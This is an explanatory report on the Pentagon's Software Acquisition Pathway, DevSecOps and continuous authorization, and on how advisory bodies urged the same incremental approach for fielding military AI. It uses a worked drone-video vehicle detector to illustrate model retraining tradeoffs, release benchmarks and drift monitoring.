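# The Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway and DevSecOps as a Model for Fielding Military AI

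## Why the Pentagon was told to buy software, and then AI, in small steps

The Software Acquisition Pathway is a set of rules under which the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) buys custom software. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, issued the rules in October 2020 so that its programs could deliver software in small, frequent releases instead of all at once at the end. Advisory bodies have urged the department to field artificial intelligence in much the same way.

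### The older sequence

At the Pentagon, a program is a funded effort, under a program manager, to develop or buy one capability, such as a fighter, a radar, or a payroll system. Under the older rules, a program moves through a fixed sequence. A military service first writes requirements, a list of what the finished system must do, and sends them through a joint approval process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). Officials then take bids and choose a contractor, who builds what the list specifies. Once the system passes its tests, it goes into production and then into sustainment, the years of repair and occasional upgrades. Software engineers call this sequence "waterfall" because work flows down from one stage to the next and does not return to earlier stages.

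Testing has two parts. Contractors and government engineers do developmental testing while the system is being built, to find faults and check technical performance. Operational testing traditionally comes near the end, when the government tries the system in realistic conditions to learn whether it works for its users. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office independent of the programs, oversees operational testing.

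Settling requirements and testing a design before production makes sense for an aircraft. *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019) traces this process to the Cold War, when the major powers were building carriers, submarines and fighters that cost enormous sums and lasted a very long time. Changing a wing after the factory has tooled up is very expensive, so it is better to debate the design and test it hard before ordering several hundred aircraft. Software, however, costs almost nothing to copy and can be corrected over a network, and the people attacking it keep changing their methods. A program that spends years on requirements before anybody writes code tends to deliver what its users needed when they drew up the list. Each later upgrade then goes through the whole procurement process again.

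The alternative is DevSecOps, which combines development, security and operations in one continuous, largely automated process. Developers make a small change, automated tools test and scan it, users get it soon afterwards, and their feedback informs the next change. Many commercial software firms already worked this way.

### The Defense Innovation Board's case for speed

*Software Is Never Done* is a May 2019 study by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists and executives who advise the secretary of defense. Congress ordered the study in Section 872 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018, the annual law that sets defense policy. Congress asked the board to review the acquisition regulations, examine ongoing software programs and propose changes, including new legislation.

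The board acknowledged that much of its advice was old. Its main chapters, which begin with *Who Cares*, list reports on the Pentagon's software going back to 1982. A 1987 task force under the computer scientist Fred Brooks blamed the department's software troubles on management rather than technology. Another, in 2000, counted 134 earlier recommendations and found that the department had carried out very few. A third proposed a separate acquisition system for information technology in 2009. The board attributed this inaction partly to incentives. Senior leaders and the youngest staff wanted change, but the people in between had built their careers on the old rules, which had produced a very strong military, and a new method offered them mostly unknown risks.

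So the board wanted to change what the department measures. Its central claim was that speed and cycle time, the time from one working release to the next, are the most important measures of a software effort. McQuade and colleagues argue that a short cycle forces a team to build the critical functions first, reveals problems while they are still cheap to fix, and lets users correct developers before they spend years on the wrong thing. The board's target was a first fielding within six months and improvements every three months after that.

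Another of its themes was digital talent. The department rotated its programmers through unrelated jobs and promoted by seniority, which it would never have done with its doctors. The remaining theme was that software differs from hardware, and that software itself comes in several kinds. The board sorted it into four types:

- **Type A:** off-the-shelf commercial applications, such as accounting or personnel software. The department should use these unmodified and change its own procedures to fit.
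- **Type B:** commercial software that the department customizes with its own settings and scripts.
- **Type C:** specialized military applications that run on ordinary commercial hardware and operating systems.
- **Type D:** custom software bound tightly to custom hardware, such as engine control or the target tracking in a ship's radar.

This sorting limits the argument for speed more than the board's slogans suggest. For business software, the board offered Facebook's release process as a model. Facebook released a change first to employees, then to 2 percent of the live service, then to everyone, with automatic alerts along the way and a stop button at the employee stage. A cycle could take as little as a few hours. A travel-booking system can use the same process, but it is harder to see what the 2 percent would be for a missile's guidance software. For Type D software, McQuade and colleagues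 themselves called for extensive formal analysis and testing, in simulation and on ground rigs, before the code reaches an active system.

### Delay as a risk to troops

The board argued that the slow acquisition process puts soldiers at risk, though it is usually defended as a way to keep bad systems away from them. The process was designed to limit risk in the hardware age, but in the board's view it moves that risk from the acquisition office to the person in the field, who has to fight without the tool or with an old version of it. McQuade and colleagues argue that late operational testing has the same effect, because the existing software stays in use in the meantime and may work poorly or have security holes. They also reject the common view in the department that moving quickly threatens security. An attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it until it is patched, so faster patching limits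 the damage.

This argument is very strong for flaws in software that troops already run, because releasing a fix carries risk but waiting means knowingly operating the faulty version. It is weaker for a new function that nobody depends on yet. Delay then means going without the function's benefit, but a hasty release can do harm that would not otherwise have happened, and with a weapon the harm may be irreversible. In its main chapters, the board bases its case on commercial practice and a handful of military units, such as the Air Force's Kessel Run software group, rather than on a count of failures in fast and slow programs. This evidence is enough to show that quick delivery is possible inside the Pentagon, but not to determine how much testing a given release can safely skip.

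### What the board recommended

The board considered three options. First, the department could use the flexibility it already had, but this depended on individuals willing to fight a "culture of no" at some risk to their careers. Second, Congress and the department could remove the worst of the existing rules, but software would still go through a system made for hardware, in which many people had to approve it. By the board's count, a program manager could face as many as 17 other officials and bodies with some oversight role, all of whom could delay the program, though most could not cancel it. Third, Congress could write separate rules for software. The board thought this would be the hardest option, but put it at the top of its ten main recommendations.

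The board's first recommendation of the ten was to create one or more new acquisition pathways built around the continuous delivery of working software. Congress would receive an automated stream of data on each program instead of occasional reports. The board drafted legislative language and suggested separate pathways for at least two classes of software, such as applications and embedded systems.

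The second concerned money. Congress appropriates defense funds in categories, called "colors of money" in Pentagon slang, that include research and development, procurement, and operations and maintenance. A tank passes through these in order. A software team may fix a bug, add a feature and improve an old function in the same week, and it can have money for one of those jobs but not another. The board proposed a single new category for software that would cover development, production and sustainment.

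Several of the other recommendations were meant to make DevSecOps workable:

- Each service should run shared infrastructure for building and testing code, so that programs stop paying for a whole factory every time they want a car.
- Testing should be automated as far as possible, with operational testing folded into development.
- One office's authorization to operate, an official's formal acceptance of the cybersecurity risk of running a system on a military network, should count in other offices too.
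- The services should form their own software units, staffed by military and civilian developers.
- Programs should swap rigid requirements for a short list of essentials and a ranked list of desired features.

The board wrote little about machine learning, but McQuade and colleagues observed that training a model is inherently different from programming. Data become more important than code, training errors differ from programming errors, and the systems can be attacked in different ways. They expected this to require "entirely new approaches and methods of developing software", and they placed the subject under research funding. They also wanted the department to collect data automatically from its systems for use in machine learning. The board never claimed that a process designed for ordinary code would work for a trained model, so later advisers who borrowed the process had to make that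 case themselves.

Congress quickly wrote the pathway into law in section 800 of the authorization act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon issued its detailed instruction in October 2020. McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025) note in *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* that the act also exempted programs on the pathway from JCIDS unless the department's acquisition executives all agreed on a streamlined version. By their count, nearly seventy-five programs were using the pathway in early 2025. Congress and the department tried out the single budget category only in a set of pilots, known as budget activity 8 or BA-8.

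### The AI commission carries the idea over

While the department was writing its new software rules, a second advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), was working on AI. Congress had created it in the authorization act for fiscal 2019. Its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had also chaired the Defense Innovation Board while it was preparing its software study. Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, worked on the study and then sat on the commission. Because of this overlap, the two bodies' agreement should carry less weight than if they had reached the same view separately.

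The commission made the link to software explicit early on. In April 2020 it published 43 recommendations, with legislative text that Congress could insert directly into its bills. Its vice chairman, Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, described the wider effort as "making the DoD more like a software company", according to C4ISRNET's *Panel wants to double federal spending on AI* (2020).

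The complete strategy, NSCAI's *The Final Report*, followed in March 2021, with 16 chapters and a set of "blueprints" giving detailed steps for government. In the report's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the government was a long way from "AI-ready" and set a 2025 deadline for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to get there. The chapter summary *AI and Warfare* defines an AI-ready department as one whose personnel have basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software they need to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations.

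The draft named three foundations, according to Global Government Forum's *US defense must have foundations for AI integration by 2025* (2021): common digital infrastructure open to the department's own AI teams and to important industry partners, a technically literate workforce, and modern business practices that use AI. The first two also appear in the board's study. The reason for sharing infrastructure is, if anything, stronger for AI, because training a model requires data and computing power as well as tools for writing code. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported from the draft that without these foundations the department had little or no chance of reaching its more ambitious goals, such as a command network linking sensors across all the services.

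The commission also adopted the argument about rules and money. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021), lists more agile acquisition, budgeting and oversight among the commission's aims for defense. These aims included wider use of specialized acquisition routes, including the software pathway, and a single budget structure for software by fiscal 2023. The board had worried about delay leaving a soldier with outdated tools, but the commission warned that a department slow to field AI could lose a war, as FedScoop reported when the final version appeared.

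### The commission's other demand

The commission called for justified confidence in AI as well as speed. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the summary of its chapter on testing, takes the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard that defines assurance as the grounds for such confidence. Under the standard, those grounds must be stronger the more heavily people depend on a system. Without such grounds, the commission expected, leaders would not adopt AI, operators would not use it and Congress would not pay for it.

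It was concerned with how trained models fail. A program that sorts images will produce some false alarms and misses, so testers need to measure how often each occurs and cannot simply look for a bug. Such systems are often brittle near the limits of what they can do, and those limits are hard to identify in advance. Adversaries can also attack them. People working with them trust them too much in some settings and too little in others, so a good score for the model alone does not show how well the model and its operator will perform together.

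NSCAI concluded that the testing methods used on older systems could not provide the assurance needed and that "an entirely new type" would have to replace them. It wanted the Pentagon to adopt a framework with continuous testing, spread testing tools across the department, and build or update physical and simulated test ranges for systems that contain AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would supply standards and metrics and keep them up to date. The commission also wanted systems to include instruments that monitor performance in use, and documentation to state when a change of setting calls for retesting or retraining.

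The commission left the department to work out a tension between these two demands. Infrastructure for fielding AI depends largely on money and organization, so the department could reasonably set a deadline for it. The new testing required research, and the commission itself called it a challenging task. If the infrastructure was ready on time but the testing was late, the department could release models faster than it could find out whether they worked.

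### What became of the advice

The commission could only advise, although FedScoop noted that many of its earlier recommendations had become law. The clearest picture of how its software and AI proposals fared comes from a March 2025 report by the Commission on Software-Defined Warfare at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The report followed more than seventy interviews and consultations with current and former officials and other specialists.

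Programs use the acquisition route, but the single budget structure does not exist. Two years after the target date, McNamara and colleagues were still describing financial rules that treat software as passing from development to production to sustainment. Under those rules, a complete system costing $250,000 or more generally counts as an investment and needs procurement money, while an annual license fee counts as an expense. A new release counts as maintenance if it doesn't significantly improve performance, and commercial software that needs engineering work before it meets its goals is paid for with research funds. Programs can spend months or years debating which rule applies. If a program requested the wrong mix of funds years earlier, it has to ask Congress to move the money or settle for a worse plan.

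The shared infrastructure was partial at best. The Pentagon set up a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, but three years later its AI teams still had trouble accessing data, tools and earlier work, and many projects ended as prototypes that nobody else could reuse. McNamara and colleagues found that testing capabilities lagged "far behind" what rapid and robust validation would require. This evidence suggests that the department was not yet AI-ready, as the commission defined it, when the deadline year began.

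### The Atlantic Council's version

The Atlantic Council group made nine recommendations, and those on AI mostly extend the earlier ones: a department-wide store of data, shared platforms for developing and deploying models, and reusable datasets ready for training. The group went further than Congress on requirements, proposing to exempt all software below the cost threshold for major programs from JCIDS, whether or not the program uses the pathway. To reach the board's goal on funding, McNamara and colleagues would let programs spend money from any existing category on any software activity, instead of creating a new category as the board had wanted. They would also end the BA-8 pilots immediately, citing poorly chosen pilots and unrealistic expectations.

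The largest change is in who should write the code. In 2019 the board wanted unmodified commercial products for ordinary business functions, but it also wanted uniformed and civilian developers to produce software for the field. By 2025, McNamara and colleagues reported growing concerns that many of the military's in-house "software factories" had become bloated, with hundreds of staff building bespoke services. They proposed making commercial software the default, requiring written justification for anything custom, and recruiting 50 to 100 experienced engineers, mainly to advise programs on what to buy. They may well be right, but the commission's sponsors included Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton, Scale AI and other companies that sell to the Pentagon, and executives from several of them sat as industry commissioners. McNamara and colleagues say the conclusions are theirs alone.

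McNamara and colleagues make two proposals on testing, and the same caution applies to the second. The first, which follows from the board's advice, is for developmental and operational testers to work in joint teams that share data. The second is for the Pentagon's test-range office to explore letting more mature vendors certify their own products against thresholds the office would help write. This would remove a bottleneck, but it would also give vendors a part in judging what they sell. The Pentagon has an independent office for operational testing precisely because programs and contractors have reasons to judge their own work favorably.

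Finally, the group proposed eleven measures for the department to track. Its goals include more than one release a week, a first release within six months, less than a day to repair a critical fault, and fewer than 10 percent of changes causing a disruption, with allowance for the type of system. At one release a week, 10 percent is about five disruptive releases a year, which is tolerable in a scheduling tool but much less so in an air-defense system. The measures come largely from ordinary software practice, and none tracks whether a trained model still gives correct answers when its input data change, so a program could do well on nearly all eleven while its model was getting worse.

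## How the pathway takes a program from a need to yearly releases

The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (DoD Instruction 5000.87, 2020) sets out the detailed rules. A program on the pathway goes through two phases, planning and execution. No sustainment phase follows, because the department expects developers to keep changing the software for as long as anyone uses it.

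### Who may enter

The pathway is for custom software written for the department. Payroll and other business systems have a separate acquisition route, but their managers may use the pathway for custom parts. An existing program can switch to the pathway entirely, or move only its software and keep its hardware on its current route. In each case the decision authority, the official responsible for the program's main decisions, signs a memorandum explaining the choice. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, a guidance site for the Pentagon's buyers, this official usually runs a group of related programs. A service's top acquisition official is the decision authority for the largest programs. The pathway sets no minimum or maximum program cost.

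Programs choose between two variants. The applications variant covers software that runs on commercial hardware or in the cloud. The embedded variant covers software inside weapon systems and other military-only equipment, and the equipment itself may follow a slower route. The department's definition of embedded software excludes firmware and software dedicated to controlling devices. That seems to rule out the engine controllers the Defense Innovation Board put in its Type D, so the embedded variant probably doesn't cover all of a weapon's code.

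Congress moved the pathway into permanent law in December 2024 and broadened eligibility. Under the U.S. Code's *Software acquisition pathways*, a program may also use the pathway to buy commercial or already developed hardware that carries the program's software. A program can therefore buy an existing drone together with new autonomy software for it, but a program designing a new drone still has to use separate routes for the hardware and the software.

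### The two exemptions

Programs on the pathway are exempt from JCIDS, the joint requirements process. Each service sets up its own shorter process, and the Joint Staff validates a requirement only if it decides that other services have a stake. The exemption was a large advantage in 2020 but is a much smaller one now, because on August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to JCIDS for all programs, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). The services now take full responsibility for their own requirements, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform* explains. One service official told Breaking Defense that the department could now go a lot faster, but still had to ask whether it was going in the right direction.

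The other exemption is from the status of major defense acquisition program, which brings extra reviews and reports and normally applies to programs that exceed spending thresholds set by Congress. A pathway program avoids that status however much it costs, unless the under secretary for acquisition or a service's acquisition chief designates it as one. It also has no acquisition program baseline, the fixed set of cost, schedule and performance targets overseers normally use to measure delays and overruns. The Defense Acquisition University strongly discourages programs from having one, because modern developers expect requirements to change as they work. That is sensible for the developers, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed target to hold the program to, since the program also updates its cost estimate every year as the plan changes.

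### Planning and its five documents

A program needs five documents before its decision authority will let it leave the planning phase.

The capability needs statement sets out, in general terms and in order of priority, what users lack and what they want the software to do. The sponsor, a senior official who speaks for the users and secures resources, approves it. The statement is meant to be short because developers work out the details later with users. However, O'Hearn and Smith (2026) report in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* that some programs still paste the specifications from a traditional requirements document into the new template. Others leave out information the software's architects need, such as how reliable the software has to be. O'Hearn, Smith and their co-author, Rita Creel, work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which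 helped to design the pathway and now advises programs on it. They describe common problems but don't count how many programs have each one.

The user agreement is a commitment that the sponsor and the program manager write together. It secures enough of the users' time for them to try early versions and help with testing. It also sets out who ranks the features, who trades features against release dates, and who decides that a release is ready for operations. O'Hearn and Smith found that programs often make these agreements at too high a level, far from the people who would use the software every day.

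The program manager writes the acquisition strategy and the decision authority approves it. The strategy covers contracts, the delivery schedule, security, and the use of the department's existing infrastructure. A related intellectual property plan commits the program to negotiate, as far as practicable, for source code, build scripts, test results and data sets. For a trained model, the data sets matter as much as the code, because without them the government would struggle to have a different company retrain the model.

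The program explains in its test strategy how developmental and operational testers will join the work early, share results and automate what they can. The decision authority approves this document too, but DOT&E gives final approval for any program on its oversight list. Embedded programs must add an assessment of safety-critical risks. The Department of Defense named no approver for the remaining document, the cost estimate, which must follow the department's general costing rules.

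Planning has no deadline. The program must make its first release within a year of obligating money for development, which means legally committing it, for instance by signing a contract. A program that spent two years on its needs statement could still be on time. Another clause of the U.S. Code is stricter and calls for a process that can field software within a year of when the process begins.

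### Execution and the first release

During execution, a roadmap and a backlog replace the old fixed specification. The roadmap lists the goals and main features of coming releases. The backlog is a ranked list of detailed user needs, and the team adds bugs, security threats and defects as it finds them. A product owner, usually a government employee from the operational side, reorders the backlog as priorities change.

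The team first builds a minimum viable product, an early version with basic functions that users can try and criticize. It doesn't have to be fit for operations. The minimum viable capability release is the first set of features good enough to field in operations and useful to the people who receive it. If the early version is already good enough, it becomes the capability release. According to O'Hearn and Smith, many teams start without properly understanding either term, so testers, users and developers expect different things from the same release.

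An application's capability release must undergo appropriate operational testing and be in operational use within a year of when funds are first obligated. New capabilities must follow at least once a year. Security patches can go out between releases, and programs are expected to work toward continuous authorization, a standing security approval that covers each new release. These limits are looser than the six and three months the Defense Innovation Board had proposed. Congress has also described a release every six months as best practice, according to the Defense Acquisition University.

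At least once a year after fielding, the sponsor and users carry out a value assessment. Taking test results into account, they judge whether the improvement to their work came in time and was worth the money. The decision authority, sponsor and program manager then use the assessment to decide on plans and resources, and can change direction or stop altogether.

The one-year deadline is somewhat flexible. A program that expects to miss it writes a corrective plan, which the decision authority must approve. The decision authority should consider another route only if the program keeps missing the deadline and has no workable plan. The Defense Acquisition University advises against releasing software just to meet an arbitrary date when an important feature needs a little more work.

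### A worked example

Suppose the Army wants software that finds vehicles in drone video and marks them for the analysts watching it. The program prepares its five documents in the second half of 2026 and obligates its first development money on January 1, 2027.

In May 2027 the developers show analysts a minimum viable product that finds trucks in recorded daylight video. The analysts complain that it marks tractors as military trucks and that its labels cover the picture. Both complaints go to the top of the backlog, and night video moves down. In October the Army runs an operational test on live video. One unit starts using the software in early December, which meets the program's deadline of January 1, 2028.

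Suppose instead that the software has to run on the onboard computer of a new drone, which military units will accept for operations on July 1, 2030. Until then, no drone is in service to run the software, but the program must still show within the first year that it is viable and effective for operational use. The program also delivers a version at least once a year to an operationally representative environment, such as a ground rig with the drone's real camera and processor. Once units accept the drone, the program must start delivering new capabilities to users every year. It should fit its releases to the drone's schedule.

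| Latest date | Application on commercial computers | Software embedded in the new drone |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | First release in operational use, after operational testing | Demonstration of viability, with a version on the realistic test rig |
| January 1, 2029 | New capabilities in use; first value assessment complete | New version on the test rig |
| January 1, 2030 | New capabilities and another value assessment | New version on the test rig |
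| July 1, 2031 | Yearly releases continue | First yearly release to units since acceptance |

The table is based on each program taking all the time it is allowed, and on the stricter of two passages about embedded software. In the policy section, the Department of Defense says embedded programs "will" deliver to a representative environment before acceptance. Later it says only that they "should" deploy upgrades yearly to a suitable environment, which could be a development environment. A program that relied on the looser wording might reach 2030 with very little evidence of how its detector performs on a real drone.

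Both versions have a fixed date and flexible contents, so the easiest way to meet the deadline is to promise less. Dropping night video is a reasonable way to do this. The program could also meet the date by fielding a detector that works only on empty desert roads, if the sponsor and testers accepted it, and the users might not formally judge its value for another year. The dates also don't require the program to retrain its model. A better map display would probably count as a new capability even if the detector stayed the same.

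Some embedded systems can't begin with a limited version. Officials on the Air Force's program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines told auditors they had ruled out an iterative strategy because all flight-critical systems must work fully from the start. Aircrew and maintainers still comment on the software every few months.

### Preferred, but not widely used

Programs were slow to adopt the pathway. The pathway had 40 programs in August 2022, a Pentagon spokesperson told Defense One (2022). Federal News Network's *DoD stands up 'SWAT team' to help speed software acquisition* later put the number at about 50. In the same article, Cara Abercrombie, then the assistant secretary for acquisition, said program managers loved the pathway but often hesitated to use it because it moved fast and skipped some usual checks.

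Hegseth tried to end this hesitation with a short order on March 6, 2025, the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025). The order made the pathway the "preferred" one for all software development in business and weapon programs. It is often said to have made the pathway the default, but Hegseth used "default" for two ways of contracting on the pathway. A Commercial Solutions Opening lets a company begin with a short description of its product instead of a full proposal, and an Other Transaction is an agreement outside most of the usual procurement regulations. Albon (2025), in *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo*, quotes an official who saw the failure to combine the pathway with such tools as the main problem.

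In practice, the order works much like a default with exceptions. New programs should adopt the pathway, at least for their software. Programs already delivering can continue as they are and switch at the next natural break, and decision authorities should ask any program that doesn't adopt the pathway to justify its choice. *In the wake of Hegseth's software memo, experts eye further change* (Albon, 2025) quotes the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, Steve Morani, as saying his phone was "blowing up" with calls from worried officials.

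Counts from that month vary a little. Albon reported 82 programs, and the Atlantic Council report gave nearly 75. Pete Modigliani, who co-wrote that report, put the number at about 85 of roughly 2,000 acquisition programs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts*. Even that is only about 4 percent. The 2,000 must include many programs that write little custom software, so the share of suitable programs using the pathway is higher, but nobody seems to have published it. No newer department-wide count appears to be public either, so it is hard to tell how much difference the order has made.

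The Pentagon has since made this preference standing policy. Paragraph 3.8 of the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since September 8, makes the pathway the preferred one for all software acquisition and repeats the two default contracting methods. The policy doesn't cover software the department funds as research or early prototypes until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. Many military AI projects are prototypes, so the preference may not reach them until fairly late. The policy still relies on the 2020 instruction for the pathway's rules.

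### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examines the Pentagon's costliest weapon programs every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covered 104 of them. Three reported using the pathway, up from none in the 2025 assessment: the Army's XM30 infantry combat vehicle, the Space Force's FORGE ground system for missile warning, and the second increment of new military GPS receivers. FORGE and the GPS program moved to the pathway only after their five years on a rapid-prototyping route had run out, with operational capability still to deliver. Their early years are therefore not evidence for or against the pathway.

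Modern development methods are much more common than the pathway. Fifty-one of the programs reported using DevSecOps, Agile (development in short cycles with regular user feedback) or something similar, down from 55 a year earlier, and 48 of the 51 were outside the pathway. GAO nonetheless describes modern approaches as spreading, because a larger share of programs now have particular elements, such as feedback from end users. Use of the metrics and management tools that GAO recommends for Agile work held steady or rose, and fewer programs used none of them. Fewer than half had a software factory, a common set of tools that developers, users and managers use to work together, or made one a key criterion in choosing a contractor.

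GAO warned in 2023 that programs using Agile outside the software pathway might not be able to oversee frequent releases properly. Those programs' requirements process was still based on the assumption that someone could specify the software in advance. GAO recommended that the department write Agile principles and oversight of Agile work into its requirements policy for every program using Agile, but the department had not done so three years later.

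These results describe large weapon programs, nearly all of them outside the pathway. GAO reviews the Pentagon's business IT programs in a separate annual report, and those programs' results don't measure the pathway either. The weapons review probably leaves out most pathway programs, since it mainly covers major defense acquisition programs and pathway programs are exempt from that status. The exemption reduces their paperwork but also makes them harder for Congress to follow.

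### Whether the pathway is faster

Nobody appears to have published data showing that the pathway delivers software faster than the alternatives. Every April and October, each program does send data to the under secretary's office, where officials use it "to monitor the effectiveness of the pathway" and not to oversee the program. Managers may report problems more honestly if the data can't be used against them. But these twice-yearly reports for the Pentagon's own use fall far short of the automated stream of data to Congress that the board had wanted.

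The public evidence that the pathway speeds up delivery is mostly testimony. In 2022 the spokesperson told Defense One of "encouraging signs" that programs could deliver faster. Four years later O'Hearn and Smith still found teams that learned of a slipped delivery date too late to do anything about it. The pathway's one-year deadline is hard to compare with GAO's average of more than 12 years for major weapon programs to deliver a capability, because most of that time goes into designing and building hardware.

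A fair comparison would need similar software on different routes and would have to account for how programs choose their route. The Defense Acquisition University lists the ability to deliver within a year as a reason to switch to the pathway, and low confidence in regular delivery as a reason to stay on the current route. Pathway programs could therefore look faster simply because fast programs joined. The university also lists failure to deliver what users expected as a reason to switch, which would make pathway programs look slower.

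## How the DevSecOps pipeline works, and what a trained model adds to it

A program that releases software every year, let alone every week, needs a fast way to check each change. Programs use a pipeline, an automated chain of steps that builds, tests, scans and deploys the software. In the drone-video example, a developer can fix the labels that covered the analysts' picture by editing code, and the pipeline will check nearly everything that matters about the edit. But the team has to retrain a model to stop the software from marking tractors as military trucks, and a pipeline designed for code checks much less of what matters about that change.

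### One code change, step by step

The Department of Defense's *Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025), a guide for program offices and engineers, defines each stage of a pipeline. The label fix would go through them roughly like this:

1. The developer moves each label to the corner of its vehicle and commits the change, which means saving it to the program's shared code repository. The commit starts the pipeline.
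2. Build tools turn the source code into a program that a computer can run. Other tools inspect the code without running it, and unit tests check small pieces separately, such as the function that positions a label.
3. If the build succeeds, the pipeline tests the pieces together. Regression tests check that the edit hasn't broken something that used to work, such as the zoom button.
4. Security tools probe the running program and check the outside components it uses. The pipeline also produces a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of those components and whatever they depend on in turn.
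5. At the release gate, the results of any tests that need a person join the automated results, and the program makes a go or no-go decision.
6. The pipeline deploys the new version, runs a quick test of its essential functions and scans it again. If the deployment fails, the system goes back to the previous release, which engineers call a rollback.
7. Monitoring tools log errors and watch the software's performance and security. New problems go into the backlog for a later release.

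The component list is useful when someone later discovers a flaw in a component, such as a free library that decodes video. A program that has kept its lists can search them for the releases that contain the library. In its 2026 software policy, the Department of War requires an accurate list for all software the department develops, buys or operates, along with a verifiable record of how each version was built.

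### Approving the pipeline instead of each release

MeriTalk reports that many defense agencies say the longest step in developing and deploying software is getting an authorization to operate, the official acceptance of a system's cyber risk. If every release needed a new authorization, a faster pipeline would only increase the number of releases waiting for one.

Continuous authorization is meant to remove the queue. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) sets three conditions for it:

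- The program monitors all of its security controls, as close to real time as is feasible, and the authorizing official can see the results on a dashboard.
- The program's defenders can respond to an attack as it happens. Scanning and patching alone don't count.
- The program builds its software according to a DevSecOps design that the department has approved, so that officials can trust where the components came from.

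The authorizing official takes the case to the security chief of the service or agency, and together they present it to the department's chief information security officer, who decides. The approval has no expiry date and lasts as long as the program maintains the required level of security. The department can revoke it, for instance after a breach caused by sloppy practice. The ordinary authorization stays in force, so a system that loses its continuous authorization can keep running.

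Under the Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, assessors examine the platform, the processes for using it and the training of the people who work on it. An applicant must already hold an authorization with no "High" or "Very High" findings. Qualified outsiders must also carry out a penetration test (a simulated attack) within 90 days and then every year.

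How the software is authorized depends on where it runs. The analysts' version of the drone software could run in the same approved environment where developers build it, and one continuous authorization could cover both. The version on the drone's onboard computer leaves that environment for a system with its own authorization, so the two sides need an agreement on how software goes out and results come back. The Department of Defense cites the Forge software factory, which builds software for Navy ships that each have their own authorization.

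All three conditions concern cyber risk, so a detector could misidentify every tractor as a military truck and still meet them. Continuous authorization is therefore not evidence that a release does its job well. For the label fix, the pipeline's own tests provide most of that evidence.

### The same pipeline with a retrained model

The detector is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and no line of code in it describes a tractor. Training adjusted the weights until the model gave mostly correct answers on labeled examples. The Department of Defense warns in its engineering guide that engineers can't debug such a model in the usual way because it has no logic for them to trace. The team instead has to collect video of tractors, have people label it, and retrain the model. Most models can't be split into parts, so the team then replaces the whole model. Retraining can change the answer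 for any vehicle, whereas moving a label leaves most of the program unchanged.

Retraining that reduces one kind of error typically increases another. Suppose the team tests the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 military trucks and 1,000 tractors. The old version finds 900 of the trucks and wrongly marks 200 tractors as trucks. The new one finds 850 trucks and wrongly marks 50 tractors. Total mistakes fall from 300 to 200, but the new version misses 50 more trucks, so analysts guarding a convoy might well prefer the old one. A pipeline built only for code would pass both versions, since both build properly, put the labels in the right place and contain no known security flaws.

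The release gate therefore needs performance benchmarks, which are minimum scores the model must reach on test data. A single overall score would hide the tradeoff between missed trucks and false alarms, so the team needs a separate score for each, preferably broken down by setting, such as desert, farmland or night. Someone also has to decide how many more false alarms to accept in order to catch one more truck. The Department of Defense says it is especially challenging to choose model scores that a pipeline can check automatically and that also relate to mission success.

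The team must also keep more records. For each version of the model, these records show which images went into training, who labeled them, what settings the training used, and which version of the surrounding code the model ran with. If version 7 starts missing trucks, the records help the team find out whether the cause was a batch of bad labels, tampering with the data or an ordinary bug. They also let the team rebuild version 6.

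Engineers call this extended process MLOps, short for machine learning operations. It resembles DevSecOps but has its own cycle of data collection, training and evaluation, and requires additional skills. The Department of Defense reports an industry consensus that an organization should be good at ordinary automated delivery before it attempts MLOps. Many Pentagon programs are still learning ordinary automated delivery.

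### Why a model can get worse when nobody changes it

A detector trained on summer video may find fewer trucks in January, when snow covers the fields and the trucks' roofs. Its weights haven't changed, and it would still give the same answers on the July images, but the new images differ from those it was trained on, a mismatch called drift. A new camera, a move from desert to forest, or an enemy who hangs nets over his trucks could have the same effect.

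Ordinary software can also fail when the world around it changes. If a weather service alters the format of its data, a flight-planning program may stop working, but it will often produce an error that somebody notices. The drifting detector marks fewer trucks but keeps running at normal speed with nothing unusual in its logs, so analysts may conclude that fewer trucks are present.

To catch drift, the program has to compare the detector's output with correct labels. Analysts could label a sample of recent video every week and count what the detector missed, which takes time but measures the problem directly. Comparing the general properties of new images with those of the training images takes less work. It can show that conditions have changed, but not whether the detector still performs well. The model's own confidence scores are a poor substitute for these checks. The Department of Defense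 cautions that they can't be read as probabilities of a correct answer or compared directly between models.

The program also needs to decide in advance how to respond to a falling score. It might investigate when the detector finds fewer than 85 percent of the trucks in the weekly sample, and stop using the detector below 75 percent. Rollback works well when a new version is worse than the old one, but it rarely helps against drift, because the older version was probably trained on the same summer video. In that case, the team has to retrain the model, limit it to conditions it can handle, or use something else.

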